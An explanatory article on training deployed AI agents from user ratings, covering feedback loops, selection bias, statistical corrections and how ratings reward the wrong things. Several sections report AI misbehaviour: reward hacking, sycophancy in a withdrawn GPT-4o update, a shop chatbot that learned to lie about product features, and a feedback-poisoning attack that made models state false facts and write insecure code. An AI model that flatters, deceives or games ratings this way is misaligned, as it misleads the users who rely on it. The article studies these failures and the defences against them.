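# Training deployed AI agents on user ratings: preference pairs, biased feedback and A/B tests

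## How a deployed AI agent learns from its users

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a code editor. The model selects an action, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next action. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model. Companies now use agents in customer support, banking, programming and office administration. Many of these companies collect feedback from users, and some train the next version of the model on it.

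At an invented company, 800 employees use an agent that answers staff questions and files tickets. They give it 10,000 tasks a month and can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any response. In one month, 280 tasks get a rating, 80 up and 200 down. The chip maker NVIDIA runs a similar assistant for its more than 30,000 employees. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people a week ask it some 2,000 questions in total, and that users left 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings in about three months. Unlike at the invented company, positive ratings outnumbered negative ones.

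### Once round the loop

The loop starts when the company deploys a policy, which is a version of the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each context. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation π(y | x) for the probability of response y in context x. The context is the model's whole input, including the employee's question, earlier messages and any tool results. Suppose an employee writes that a laptop has lost its network connection. The current policy might give a 70% chance to responses that list things to try and a 30% chance to responses that file a ticket at once, and training the model changes these probabilities.

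The first people to use a new policy are often dogfood users, meaning employees who use their own company's product before or alongside the public. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of deployed agents and found that 52% of the agents mainly served employees. Teams interviewed for the paper said they released agents internally first because errors do less harm there and somebody is at hand to catch them. Companies can also train on employees' interactions first. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, trained its Copilot models on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and since 24 April 2026 it has also used those of customers on its free and individual plans, unless they opt out.

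While people use the agent, the company logs the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in each task, called a trajectory. For the broken laptop, the trajectory might consist of a question, a search of the help pages, two suggestions, the reply "still nothing", a call to the ticket system and a ticket number. Without this record, a thumbs-down is hard to interpret. One NVIDIA employee asked how many vacation days the company's Canadian staff get, and the assistant replied that it lacked the information. The cause was in the log. A routing component had sent the question to the part of the system that holds public-holiday calendars, but the answer was in the company policies. However, NVIDIA's privacy rules restricted the storage of complete question-answer pairs.

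Next the company turns the logs, ratings and comments into training data and trains a candidate policy. One common method is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training needs far more scores than people could give by hand, so they usually come from a reward model, a second model that engineers train on human judgements to score responses nobody has judged. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Meta that estimates the probability that a user will mark a response with a heart.

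Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of two responses to the same context, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. With either method, engineers normally keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference policy, and the training objective discourages the new policy from moving far from it. Otherwise, training could push the policy towards odd responses that score well only because nobody has judged anything like them.

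The candidate then has to outperform the version in use. Companies run it on stored test questions, and staff try it by hand. If it passes, the company runs an A/B test, in which it assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes in the two groups, or arms. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model developed at Meta. The developers typically gave each arm 10% of the traffic and read the results after a week.

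Their twelfth version shows why this step is needed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But when the new version was tested with live users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

The last step is to release the candidate or reject it, and a candidate with a good A/B result may still be unfit to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in offline tests and with a small group of live users, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. The training had included a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

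Companies repeat this loop at very different speeds. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb cut the time to update a customer-support system from three months to weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent at the software company Cursor that gets a new version as often as every five hours. Faster updates help because training tends to work best on on-policy data, meaning responses produced by the same version that is being trained. When the loop is slow, engineers end up correcting the behavior of a model that has since changed.

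Many companies that run agents never train a model. In 14 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, the teams used off-the-shelf models and improved the agent by rewriting its instructions. They said that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and the share may have changed since the study's data was gathered in 2025. A team can also train only part of an agent, as NVIDIA's engineers did when they used the feedback to retrain just the router and a model that rewrites questions before a search.

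### Why companies want users as well as annotators

Human judgements usually come from paid annotators, who compare responses according to written guidelines. Annotators are expensive, while clicks from users are free. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks and much of the early batches likely to be discarded.

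Money is the less important argument for learning from users, however. Han and colleagues object that annotators apply researchers' written priorities, which everyday users may not share. An annotator comparing two replies about a broken laptop also doesn't need the laptop repaired, as the user does. Misra and colleagues argue that people who correct an agent's draft need the result, which is a reason to expect corrections of reasonable quality. Cursor argues that learning from real users makes training more realistic. Its engineers train mainly in simulated coding environments, and they find the computer much easier to simulate than the person giving instructions.

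Airbnb's experiment offers some evidence that people judge replies better while doing real work. Forty support workers compared pairs of suggested replies while they served customers, and reviewers then checked whether each stated preference fitted what the worker had sent. The agreement score was 0.83, against 0.64 for the company's earlier offline process. The offline process also relied on spreadsheets, so better tools may account for part of the gap. The workers were also assigned to annotate alongside their normal job, which is quite different from an employee clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they feel like it.

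A company can't control which users give feedback or why. It can have three annotators judge the same response and throw out the cases where they disagree, but it can't make a busy employee rate a ticket. Some users also give feedback for reasons that annotation guidelines would not allow. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. Some users were praising the model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. A company that trained on praise without filtering it would therefore also be training its model to go along with jailbreaks.

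Nie and colleagues, on Meta's chat team, used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward and user signals as a supporting one, because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It is less clear whether an office agent should follow the same ranking, since annotators can judge whether a chat is engaging but may not know whether a ticket went to the right department.

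### Four kinds of signal

An explicit rating takes one click and records only whether the user found the response good or bad. Ratings are easy to count, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but few responses are rated. The rating rate, which is the share of responses that receive any rating, is 2.8% at the invented company, counting one response per task. Heart reactions in Meta's assistant are much rarer, at about 0.1% of the model's messages.

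Users can say what was wrong with an answer in a written comment. At NVIDIA the thumbs icons open a form where employees can comment on an answer's sources, relevance and clarity. A comment such as "this is the travel policy for contractors, I'm permanent staff" gives an engineer a place to start looking for the fault. But Shukla and colleagues found that users sometimes blamed the wrong thing, which is understandable when they see only the final answer and the fault occurred three components earlier. A comment also needs more work than a click before it can be used for training, because someone or something has to write the response that the user should have received.

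Edits to the output supply that better response directly. Suppose the agent drafts a ticket and the employee changes "low priority" to "urgent" and adds a room number before sending it. Misra and colleagues show that this one act yields three kinds of training material:

- an example to imitate, namely the edited ticket
- a preference, since the employee evidently liked the edited version better than the draft
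- a cost, measured by how much text the employee had to change, with zero for a draft sent as it stood

The three can conflict. People often repair a draft only until it is good enough, so the edited ticket may be better than the original but still a poor example to copy. A draft left unedited is also ambiguous, because the employee may not have read it.

The largest source of feedback is user behaviour, which the company can record without asking anyone. Users regenerate a response, rephrase the question, abandon the task or come back the next day. Meta's chat team tracked whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Cursor measures whether the agent's code stays in the user's project and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Users' replies to an agent also count as behaviour, since people write them to get the task done, not to inform the company. *SWE-chat* (2026),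 a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts users' pushback into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something is broken.

In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled message by message, more than half of the users' later messages contained some feedback, nearly all of it negative. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classify every message as positive feedback, negative feedback or none, it matched the human labels only 55% of the time. A stronger model would presumably classify messages more accurately, but it could infer little from a user's silence. An employee who closes the window after one answer may have what they needed, or may have given up and phoned the help desk.

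### Three questions about 280 clicks

The invented company has ratings for 280 tasks and none for the other 9,720. If the tasks people rate differ systematically from those they don't, the ratings will misrepresent how well the agent performs overall, an error known as selection bias. Even a sincere thumbs-up can mislead, because a user may give it for a friendly tone when the ticket itself was wrong.

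A thumbs-down alone isn't enough to train an agent with direct preference optimization (DPO), because it marks a single response as bad and DPO needs two responses to the same context. When a task has many steps, a rating at the end also doesn't show which step was responsible for it.

A rise in thumbs-up ratings after a policy update could come from better work, flattery or luck, so the company may not know whether the new policy is better. Of the 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products.

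## Who leaves a rating and who does not

The invented company has 280 ratings for 10,000 tasks, so its feedback is sparse and may also have selection bias. Collecting more ratings fixes sparsity but not selection bias.

Having few ratings causes random error. If the 280 rated tasks were a random sample of all 10,000, the approval share (the share of ratings that are thumbs-up) would differ from the agent's true quality only by chance. The approval share here is 80 out of 280, or 29%, and the standard 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 5 percentage points either way. With a hundred times as many ratings, the margin would be about half a point.

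Suppose the agent actually handles 80% of its tasks well, but employees are far more likely to rate a bad response than a good one. A hundred times as many ratings from the same kinds of employee would still give an approval share of 29%, and the company would be very sure of a figure that is 51 points too low. Correctly judging 280 randomly chosen tasks would usually give an estimate between 75% and 85%.

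### How often people rate

Most published rating rates are a few percent or less. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the responses, a rate of 0.6%. The rate was 2% when counted by conversation, so a company can compare its own rate with a published one only if both use the same denominator. Every response had thumbs buttons, and Nam and colleagues attribute the shortage of ratings to a lack of motivation to interrupt work.

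NVIDIA's staff assistant received ratings more often, on very roughly 5% of questions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for production systems, taken from an earlier technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. The invented company's 2.8% is therefore fairly ordinary.

Users express approval or disapproval more often in their messages than by clicking a rating. When Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' messages, about 7% were negative and 1% positive, which together is 13 times the rate of clicks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in *WildChat*, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. There, 26.5% of user messages repeat a request with some correction or clarification, and only 1.25% express praise. Some of those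 corrections aren't complaints, because the user is just refining a vague first request. The imbalance probably arises because users have to write again to fix a bad answer but can leave after a good one.

Reading the messages therefore gives a company more feedback but does not remove the selection bias. In the Google study, a third of conversations contained only one user message, so there was no follow-up message to classify. The study also left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, which would include people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up on it. The classifier, a small model from 2024, agreed with human labels on 75% of the messages the researchers checked.

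Ratings also cluster by subject. Han and colleagues observed that heart reactions in Meta's assistant are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly lower in quality than random requests, so a collection of praised responses would over-represent poorly written requests as well as satisfied users.

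### The same counts fit very different agents

A small model shows how far selection can distort the approval share. Let N be the number of tasks and q the agent's true quality, meaning the share of its responses that are good. Let r₊ be the chance that a good response gets a rating, and r₋ the chance that a bad one does. For simplicity, assume that every rating is correct, so that good responses only ever get a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down. The expected counts are:

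- thumbs-up: N · q · r₊
- thumbs-down: N · (1 − q) · r₋

At the invented company, N is 10,000. If q is 80%, r₊ is 1% and r₋ is 10%, the agent gives 8,000 good responses, which get 80 thumbs-up, and 2,000 bad ones, which get 200 thumbs-down. These counts match the company's.

However, an agent with a quality of only 29% would produce the same counts if employees rated good and bad responses equally often. Many other combinations fit too:

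| True quality (q) | Chance that a good response gets a rating (r₊) | Chance that a bad response gets a rating (r₋) | Expected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 80 up, 200 down |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% | 80 up, 200 down |
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 80 up, 200 down |
| 95% | 0.84% | 40% | 80 up, 200 down |

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict the same data. The company has two counts and three unknowns, so it can't solve for q. It knows only that at least 80 responses were good and at least 200 were bad, so q is between 0.8% and 98%. More ratings of the same kind would not show which row of the table is correct.

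Dividing one expected count by the other makes the distortion easier to see:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q / (1 − q) × r₊ / r₋

When q is 80%, there are four good responses for every bad one. Employees are ten times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, so the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. NVIDIA's engineers said that users report bad answers more readily than good ones, even though thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down. Both can be true under the formula because, when most answers are good, thumbs-up can outnumber thumbs-down even if each bad answer is likelier to be rated.

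The approval share can still help a company track its agent's quality over time, as long as the rating rates stay the same. If quality rises from 80% to 90%, the expected counts become 90 up and 100 down, and the approval share rises from 29% to 47%. This change exaggerates the improvement but is in the right direction. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down grows by the correct factor, 2.25, because r₊ / r₋ cancels out.

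But rating rates can change for reasons unrelated to quality. If a redesign makes the thumbs-down button harder to reach and r₋ falls to 5%, the company will get 80 up and 100 down, and its approval share will rise to 44% though the agent is no better. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* suggests that users would give more written feedback if they knew that a model would learn from it. The two versions in an A/B test may also draw ratings at different rates, which complicates the comparison.

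For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude models that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share carried a risk that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers could not tell how much of this growth came from changes in the conversations and how much from changes in the raters. They raise the possibility that better models give people fewer plain failures to complain about, so every other kind of conversation makes up more of the rated sample. In that case, a problem could appear to grow in the ratings while staying equally common in real use.

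### Missing not at random

The statistics of missing data distinguish three cases according to why values are missing:

- Ratings are *missing completely at random* if every response has the same chance of getting one.
- They are *missing at random*, a rather confusing name, if the chance depends only on things that the company has recorded, such as the topic.
- They are *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the unseen rating itself, even among responses that look alike in the company's records.

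The staff agent's ratings fall under the last case whenever r₊ and r₋ differ among otherwise similar tasks. This case is the hardest because the company would need the missing ratings to learn how they differ from the ones it has.

Researchers met this problem years earlier in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products. Ratings there are often too flattering, whereas a help-desk agent's are likely to be too harsh. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues note in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) that people typically watch and rate films they like and rarely rate films they don't.

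Researchers can expose the skew by having the same people rate things they did not choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a survey in which 5,400 users of Yahoo's music service each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same users had given to songs they chose themselves. Because the same people gave both sets of ratings, differences in taste between raters and non-raters can't explain a gap between the two sets. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) concludes from the research on this question that most ratings in real recommender systems are missing not at random.

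Schnabel and colleagues showed that this skew can make the worse of two systems look better. They took a complete table of film ratings, so they knew every true value, and revealed about 5% of it in a pattern that imitated real users. Then they scored two systems for predicting ratings. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. The second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026. When the researchers averaged over only the visible ratings, the first system's error was 0.011 and the second's was 0.173. The first system appeared far better because hardly any of the one-star films it had misjudged were visible.

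### Weighting each rating by its chance

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the skew by counting each rating for similar unrated responses too. Each rating's weight is one divided by the propensity, which is the chance that a response gets rated. At the invented company, a good response has a 1% chance, so each thumbs-up counts as 100 responses. A bad response has a 10% chance, so each thumbs-down counts as 10. The 80 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 good responses and the 200 thumbs-down represent 2,000 bad ones, which gives the correct quality of 80%.

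Schnabel and colleagues proved that the weighted average is right on average if the propensities are correct and none is zero. In their film experiment it gave 0.102 and 0.026, the true errors of the two systems. They also trained with the weights, dividing each rating's contribution to the training objective by its propensity. A thumbs-up at the invented company would then count ten times as much as a thumbs-down.

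The correction makes the estimate less stable because a few ratings carry large weights. Ten extra thumbs-up in a month could easily occur by chance and would add 1,000 good responses to the estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known 10,000 tasks often helps. In this example, it cuts the typical random error from about 9 points to about 2 but adds a small bias.

A more serious difficulty is that the company doesn't know r₊ or r₋. It does know how many tasks there were, so it needs to learn only one of the two. If r₋ is 10%, the 200 thumbs-down represent 2,000 bad responses, the other 8,000 must be good, and quality is 80%. If r₋ is 5%, there were 4,000 bad responses and quality is 60%. If it is 20%, there were 1,000 and quality is 90%. Guessing 10% when the true rate is half or double that therefore puts the quality estimate off by 20 or 10 percentage points.

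Engineers can use the logs to estimate how the chance of a rating varies with the topic, the department or the time of day, but not how it varies with quality, since nobody knows the quality of the unrated responses. *Asymmetric Tri-training* treats accurate propensities as critical to all propensity-based methods. One of these, doubly robust estimation, combines the weights with a model's predictions of the missing ratings and tolerates an error in one of the two. But if the engineers build both from the same volunteered ratings and ignore how quality affects the chance of a rating, both may be wrong. Weighting also can't correct for employees who never rate anything, because their propensity is zero. The company can use other people's ratings in their place only if it assumes that the two groups have similar experiences.

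### Reweighting by topic

Topics are easier to observe than quality. The company can sort all its tasks by topic, work out the approval share within each topic, and average those shares, weighting each topic by how common it is among all tasks, rated or not. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. If the chance of a rating depends only on the topic, post-stratification gives the same answer as inverse propensity weighting.

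Suppose another company also has 10,000 tasks and 280 ratings. Half of its 2,000 laptop problems go well, and users rate 10% of them, giving 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Of its 8,000 questions about leave, 87.5% go well, and users rate 1% of them, giving 70 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Overall, 170 of the 280 ratings are thumbs-up, or 61%. Weighting each topic's approval share by its share of tasks gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%, which is the true success rate.

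This works because good and bad responses within each topic are equally likely to get a rating. If employees with laptop problems are ten times more likely to rate a bad response than a good one, and so are employees with questions about leave, the approval share is too low in both topics and so is any average of the two. Using narrower topics helps only if they explain why people leave ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of identical password reset requests, where frustrated users may well give more feedback than satisfied ones.

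### What a Bayesian correction adds

A Bayesian model can include a rough idea of how people rate. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown values before any data comes in, and updates it with the observed counts. A hierarchical model does this for many topics at once and assumes they have something in common, so the estimate for a topic with three ratings also uses data from topics with more.

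Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco tested several such models on simulated ratings. They started from *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. By that standard, 62.5% of the responses were good. An algorithm grouped the requests into 18 topics and left out about half of the requests because they fitted no topic well. For each topic, the researchers drew a baseline rating rate between 2% and 12% and a factor for how much more likely bad responses were to be rated than good ones. They then hid the scores of the unrated responses and had each model estimate the overall share of good responses.

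In the main experiment, where the factor could be as high as 10, the plain approval share was 26%, or 36 points too low. Four Bayesian models with only vague priors missed by 22 to 33 points. Each failed in its own way:

- One assumed equal rating rates for good and bad responses within a topic, which is the same assumption as in topic reweighting, and came out 26 points too low.
- Another allowed the two rates to differ but assumed that they were the same in every topic. It overcorrected and put quality at 85%.
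- A third let both rates vary by topic. It was too flexible for the data, with two counts and three unknowns in each topic, and ended up 32 points too low.
- The last used a single quality and a single pair of rating rates for the whole system, and was 25 points too low.

The fifth model added informative priors on the rating rates. It assumed that about 7% of good responses get a rating and that bad ones are about 2.5 times as likely to get one, with a good deal of leeway around both figures. Its estimate was 55%, less than 8 points from the truth. The researchers then varied the strength of the bias:

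| Largest possible factor favouring ratings of bad responses | Error of the approval share | Error after topic reweighting | Error with informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no such bias) | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 31 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the approval share as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in the detailed results start at 2.5 points. When users were no more likely to rate bad responses than good ones, the plain approval share was much more accurate than the model with informative priors, which corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A company should therefore have some evidence that its unhappy users are more likely to leave ratings before it applies such a correction.

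The good results also depend heavily on the priors, which were close to the simulation's settings. The assumed 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew the baseline rates. Ratings were also plentiful, at nearly 17% of interactions in the main experiment, well above the 0.5% to 5% that the paper gives for real systems. In 50 repetitions with new random biases, the model's 95% interval always contained the true quality but was typically 40 points wide.

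For companies without this knowledge, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the priors from the feedback dashboard, provisionally assuming that half of all responses are good. At the invented company, 0.8% of tasks get a thumbs-up and 2% get a thumbs-down, so this method doubles the 0.8% to get an r₊ of 1.6% and puts the ratio of r₋ to r₊ at 2.5. With those values, the only share of good responses that fits the counts is the assumed 50%, but the true share in the example is 80%.

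Morandi and Viswanathan respond to the charge of circularity by arguing that the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible quality, which they take to be between 30% and 70%. But the deployment they cite to show the size of the problem had an estimated true quality of 83%, compared with an approval share of 34%. Wide priors let the interval extend higher, but the centre of the estimate still depends on the provisional guess.

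The company can't solve this problem by choosing the model that fits its ratings best. In the experiment, the model that assumed equal rating rates fitted the simulated counts almost as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate was still 26 points off. The ratings people had left were consistent with both models and gave no information about which was correct.

### Asking a random sample

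The company can reduce this uncertainty by asking for judgements on randomly chosen tasks. Suppose the software asks "Did this solve your problem?" after 300 such tasks, and 240 employees answer, 190 of them (79%) with yes. The figure for all 300 tasks would then be between 63%, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, and 83%, if they were all happy. Leaving aside sampling error, this range is far narrower than the 0.8% to 98% that the volunteered ratings allow.

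The method assumes that most people respond and that they know whether the task went well. If only 30 of the 300 answered, the selection problem would return. People may also answer carelessly when a question interrupts their work, so a company would want to ask each employee rarely. It could instead have reviewers judge the random sample. This avoids non-response, but reviewers, like annotators, may not know how a task turned out. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their correction against a small set of human-judged interactions.

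A random sample also makes the volunteered ratings more useful. Once the company knows that about 80% of responses are good, it can calculate that r₊ is 1% (80 thumbs-up from 8,000 good responses) and r₋ is 10% (200 thumbs-down from 2,000 bad ones). It can apply these rates to later months, and repeat the survey when it changes the interface or a new department starts using the agent. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes similar methods for recommender systems, which use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the propensities estimated from a large biased one. It also notes that unbiased ratings are costly and therefore few. A few hundred are enough, though, to measure one agent's overall quality.

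### Heavy and malicious raters

When most people don't rate, those who do have a lot of influence. Suppose that five of the invented company's 800 employees each give 20 thumbs-down in a month. They account for 1% of the tasks but half of the thumbs-down. Without their ratings, the approval share would be 44% instead of 29%. If the company trains on all the ratings, more than a third of its examples will reflect the work and tastes of these five people.

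These employees may be sincere, and their complaints may be the most useful the company gets. But the company learns less about the agent in general from 20 ratings by one person than from 20 ratings by 20 people, so the 5-point margin of error given at the start of this section is too small. The company can limit how many ratings per person enter the training data, or give every rater the same total weight. Equal weights would change what the company measures, however, because an employee who uses the agent all day would count no more than one who uses it once a month.

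Some raters may want to do harm. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in experiments that a single user without special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes on the responses. The altered models stated invented facts, repeated false financial news or wrote less secure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the models' scores on a general test barely changed, so a routine check before release could miss the attack's effects. The attack worked with both DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad.

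The researchers used small open models and simulated the feedback, so the experiments don't show that anyone has done this to a commercial product. A few hundred votes would also be a tiny fraction of the ratings at a large provider. Hillel and colleagues doubt that this is much protection, and point to other research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. An internal agent with 280 ratings a month has too few to dilute a hostile user's votes. But employees usually sign in, so the company can trace an odd cluster of votes to an account and remove those votes before training. Statistical corrections for selection bias can't replace such checks, and Morandi and Viswanathan state that theirs assumes honest ratings.

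## What a rating rewards, and what happens when a model is trained on it

Suppose every employee at the invented company rated every response honestly. There would be no selection bias, and the company would know exactly what share of responses its employees approved of. It still wouldn't know what share were correct or turned out to help, because a rating records only whether the employee approved when they clicked, based on what was on the screen.

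For example, an employee asks how many days of unused leave carry over to next year. The agent answers ten, and the employee clicks thumbs-up. The real limit is five, and in January the employee loses the rest. A colleague who asks the same question gets the correct answer, is disappointed and clicks thumbs-down. Training on these two ratings would make the wrong answer more likely.

A reward model trained on ratings estimates P(thumbs-up | x, y), the probability that a user approves of response y in context x. More ratings make the estimate more accurate, but it remains an estimate of approval. Relying on approval does little harm when users can see at once whether a response worked, as when a laptop reconnects to the network. The gap between approval and whether the response worked matters more when users can't check the answer or when the consequences come later.

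### Four distortions in chat ratings

For Meta's character chat, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals: thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation. Only the thumbs-up and continuation models were reliable enough to use. In a small study, their scores agreed well with those of the model trained on annotators' preferences. The team still judged these scores unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they were prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. The paper attributes this problem to four biases.

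Feedback often comes late, because users tend to leave an early clarifying question unrated and click thumbs-up when they get a concrete answer. At the invented company, the agent might ask which building an employee is in before filing a ticket, and the employee might give a thumbs-up only after receiving the ticket number. Meta's reward models treat a missing click as a negative example, so the question would count against the agent even though the ticket depended on it. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs models favoured wordy responses over clarifying questions. An agent trained on such scores would learn to guess the building. Having employees rate every reply might not solve this, since a question hasn't yet given them anything to approve of.

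Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them a good night. A reward model trained on these ratings can give high scores to pleasantries wherever they occur. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies by task, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the task. Suppose employees give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers about leave and 40% of answers about laptops, and the two topics are equally common. A model that predicts thumbs-up for every leave answer and thumbs-down for every laptop answer is right 75% of the time. But it gives a good and a bad answer to the same question the same score, so it can't help choose between them.

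Finally, satisfaction with earlier turns carries over into later ratings. An employee who has had three useless suggestions may give a thumbs-down to a correct fourth, and an employee who is already pleased may approve of a poor reply. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest response.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect training, even when the reward model does not cause the problem. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the conversations used as prompts, because a language model tends to imitate the style of its own earlier replies. Cleaning the ratings would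 not have prevented this, so the team also started to clean the prompts.

### Refusals and agreement

Users seldom like being refused, even when the refusal is correct. An agent should refuse to tell an employee a colleague's salary, for example, but the employee may well give that response a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions at Meta sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. They tried to filter such cases out of its training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

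Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A common explanation is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models learn this preference from human judgements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three public datasets in which people chose between responses. They had a language model grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

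Raters had a small overall preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on pairs of responses, they preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's set of crowdworker judgements and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

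Chatbot Arena is the closest of these datasets to a thumbs rating, because its voters are ordinary users. When its users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, by contrast, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. How much ratings reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even deserved approval can mislead a model, which may learn that agreement itself earns a reward if most users in the data are right.

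Thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude models are consistent with this. The conversations that *Who's in Charge?* flagged as risky for the user had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's words or judgements, often because they already regretted doing so. Users can apparently penalise a harm in their ratings once they have noticed it.

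These figures are correlations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study also used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit the worrying behaviour. The picks showed that behaviour about as often as responses chosen without the model, so the model neither favoured the behaviour, as users apparently did, nor penalised it.

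### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, directly measured the gap between approval and later benefit. They simulated a shop with three products. The chatbot could see every feature and price, while the customer had to ask. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a feature they needed, such as 8K resolution in a television. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

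The researchers had a large language model play the customers and compare pairs of conversations, then trained smaller models on its preferences. When the simulated customers gave feedback right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their true score fell below zero. The chatbot had started to claim that products had features they lacked.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on hindsight feedback, which the simulated customer gave after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. That outcome did not depend on the chatbot's promises, so raising the customer's hopes no longer led to better feedback.

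They then tested both chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and a second after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
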